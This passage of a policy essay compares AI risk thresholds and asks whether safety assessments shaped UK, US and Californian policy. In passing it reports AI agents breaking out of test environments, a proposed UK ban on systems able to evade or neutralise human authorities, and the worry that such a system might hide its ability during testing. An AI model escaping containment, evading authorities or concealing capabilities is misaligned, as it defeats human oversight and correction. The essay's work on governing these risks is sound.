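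The EU and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of training the leading models has grown about 3.5 times a year. At that rate, even if computing had not become any cheaper, training runs would go from the lower threshold to the higher one in under two years.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a lack of consensus on compute thresholds. Some researchers support them, some reject them as a poor proxy for risk, and others would use them only alongside better measures. Officials can measure training compute reliably, but it may be a poor indicator of the danger a model poses. Data on how people use a released model can be a better one, but they are harder to collect and available only after release.

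Bengio and colleagues note that such thresholds can also miss what a model gains from extra computing power at the time of use. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review, treats training compute as a first filter, as the California report does. That seems sensible if a closer test follows. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to replace the measure when it stops working, as well as raise or lower the threshold.

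Companies mostly use thresholds based on what a model can do, which are more directly related to the danger but much harder for outsiders to verify. They also respond differently to the same label. In the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compare, a "high" rating led OpenAI to require safeguards, Microsoft to require further review and mitigation, and Meta to withhold the model. An official told only that a model was "high risk" would not know whether the public could use it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) warn in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that without common minimum thresholds, companies could enter a race to the bottom on safety.

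*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that the existing thresholds are also mostly qualitative. If a company promises to act when its model could "meaningfully assist" a novice with a weapon, two honest testers could disagree about whether the same results met that threshold.

For misuse, Anterola and colleagues propose deriving thresholds from expected harm, taking into account how a developer releases the model. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people a year would try to make a weapon, and a model raises each person's chance of success by one in 100,000. That adds a 1% chance of an attack each year. If the developer offers the model only through a service whose filters stop nine in ten of these people, the added chance falls to 0.1%. If the limit were 0.1% a year, the filtered service would just meet it, while a downloadable version without the filters would exceed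 it tenfold.

The example also shows why such a threshold is hard to set. Nobody knows how many people would try, and the 2025 biology trial could not rule out a useful boost or no boost. If the number of attempts were ten times higher, the filtered service would fail too.

Bengio and colleagues list the level of risk at which mitigation should become mandatory as one of the evidence gaps for loss of control. This gap is partly scientific, because researchers do not know how the abilities they see in tests translate into a real loss of control. More research could make a threshold more accurate, but even with a perfect estimate of the risk, a government would still face the political decision of what chance of disaster to accept.

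*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for setting "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety while data are scarce. This works best when crossing a threshold has mild consequences, and officials should want better evidence before they attach a ban to a rough threshold.

The British bill on superintelligence would ban systems able to cause serious damage to national security by neutralising or evading human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This describes the danger well, but the bill's most severe consequence then depends on the ability that is hardest to measure. A safe test is hard to imagine, since a system with this ability might hide it. The bill would therefore also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs for building such a system. Officials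 would then need a second threshold to decide when a precursor had become dangerous.

Another weakness of voluntary thresholds is that companies can change them. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Whether Anthropic paused would therefore depend partly on its rivals' progress, even if the model were just as dangerous. The company's concern is understandable, because a pause by one developer may achieve little if the others continue, and this is the usual reason for applying a rule to all developers by law.

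### Whether the assessments changed anything

The clearest case of influence is in California. A report that Newsom had commissioned came out in June 2025. A month later, the sponsor of SB 53 added transparency rules to his bill, and when Newsom signed it, his office said the law built on the report. The law also requires a state department to recommend regular updates to its definitions, much as Bommasani and colleagues had advised for thresholds.

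Even here, the report may not have changed many minds. SB 1047 had already included safety plans, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, also wrote SB 53. The report may have been more useful for showing Newsom which parts of the earlier bill he could accept than for persuading sceptics that the danger is real.

In Britain, ministers cite the AI Security Institute's tests but seem to have reacted more to events. Narayan cited a test result from May in his September statement, but in July the government was still answering questions about AI legislation by pointing to a bill for growth. Between then and the statement, the incidents came to light and the prime minister changed. On 20 July the new prime minister gave Narayan a wider role and a seat at Cabinet meetings. The timing alone doesn't show which of these led to the statement.

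The statement does not mention the International AI Safety Report, although Narayan had written a foreword to it seven months earlier and called it "an essential tool for policymakers". The statement describes agents breaking out of test environments but omits the report's findings on how likely a loss of control was. The report may still have informed his advisers.

Parliament also responded to people and events. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) cites whistleblowers, resignations by safety experts and warnings from security officials as reasons for the inquiry. The Joint Committee on Human Rights is a partial exception because it had been working since July 2025 and wrote that many high-profile developments came after it had finished taking evidence. Those developments therefore can't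 account for most of its findings.

The American order of June 2026 is the best example of a government acting before an incident. It came before the July breach at Hugging Face, and Crowell & Moring link it to concern about what new models could do. Evidence about capabilities can apparently prompt a government to act, at least when the danger is familiar, such as hacking. It is unclear whether officials relied on a published assessment or on warnings from the companies.

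Economic aims have influenced decisions both for and against regulating AI. Liz Kendall, then Britain's science secretary, called AI "the engine of economic power and of hard power" and spoke of a "race for the future" (*Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, 2026). Ministers with that view have reason to avoid rules that might slow companies down. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also emphasised growth, estimating that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. But it saw this as a reason to regulate, arguing that businesses and the public would not adopt AI they did not trust.

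Rivalry between countries is a stronger reason for governments not to act on evidence they accept. Bengio and colleagues note that a country may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow its own developers if it expects others not to follow. Suppose a country's companies account for a fifth of a global danger. Strict rules on those companies could remove at most a fifth of the danger, but the country would bear the full cost, so a minister who accepted everything in an assessment could still reject the rules.

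British ministers have an especially good excuse, because firms based in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models. But the EU applies its duties to any company that offers a model on its market, wherever the company trained it. Britain could do something similar, though its smaller market gives it less power to make companies comply. Such a rule would not cover a model that a foreign company used only internally, like the main model in the July breach. Covering those models would require agreement from other governments. The Commons committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety.
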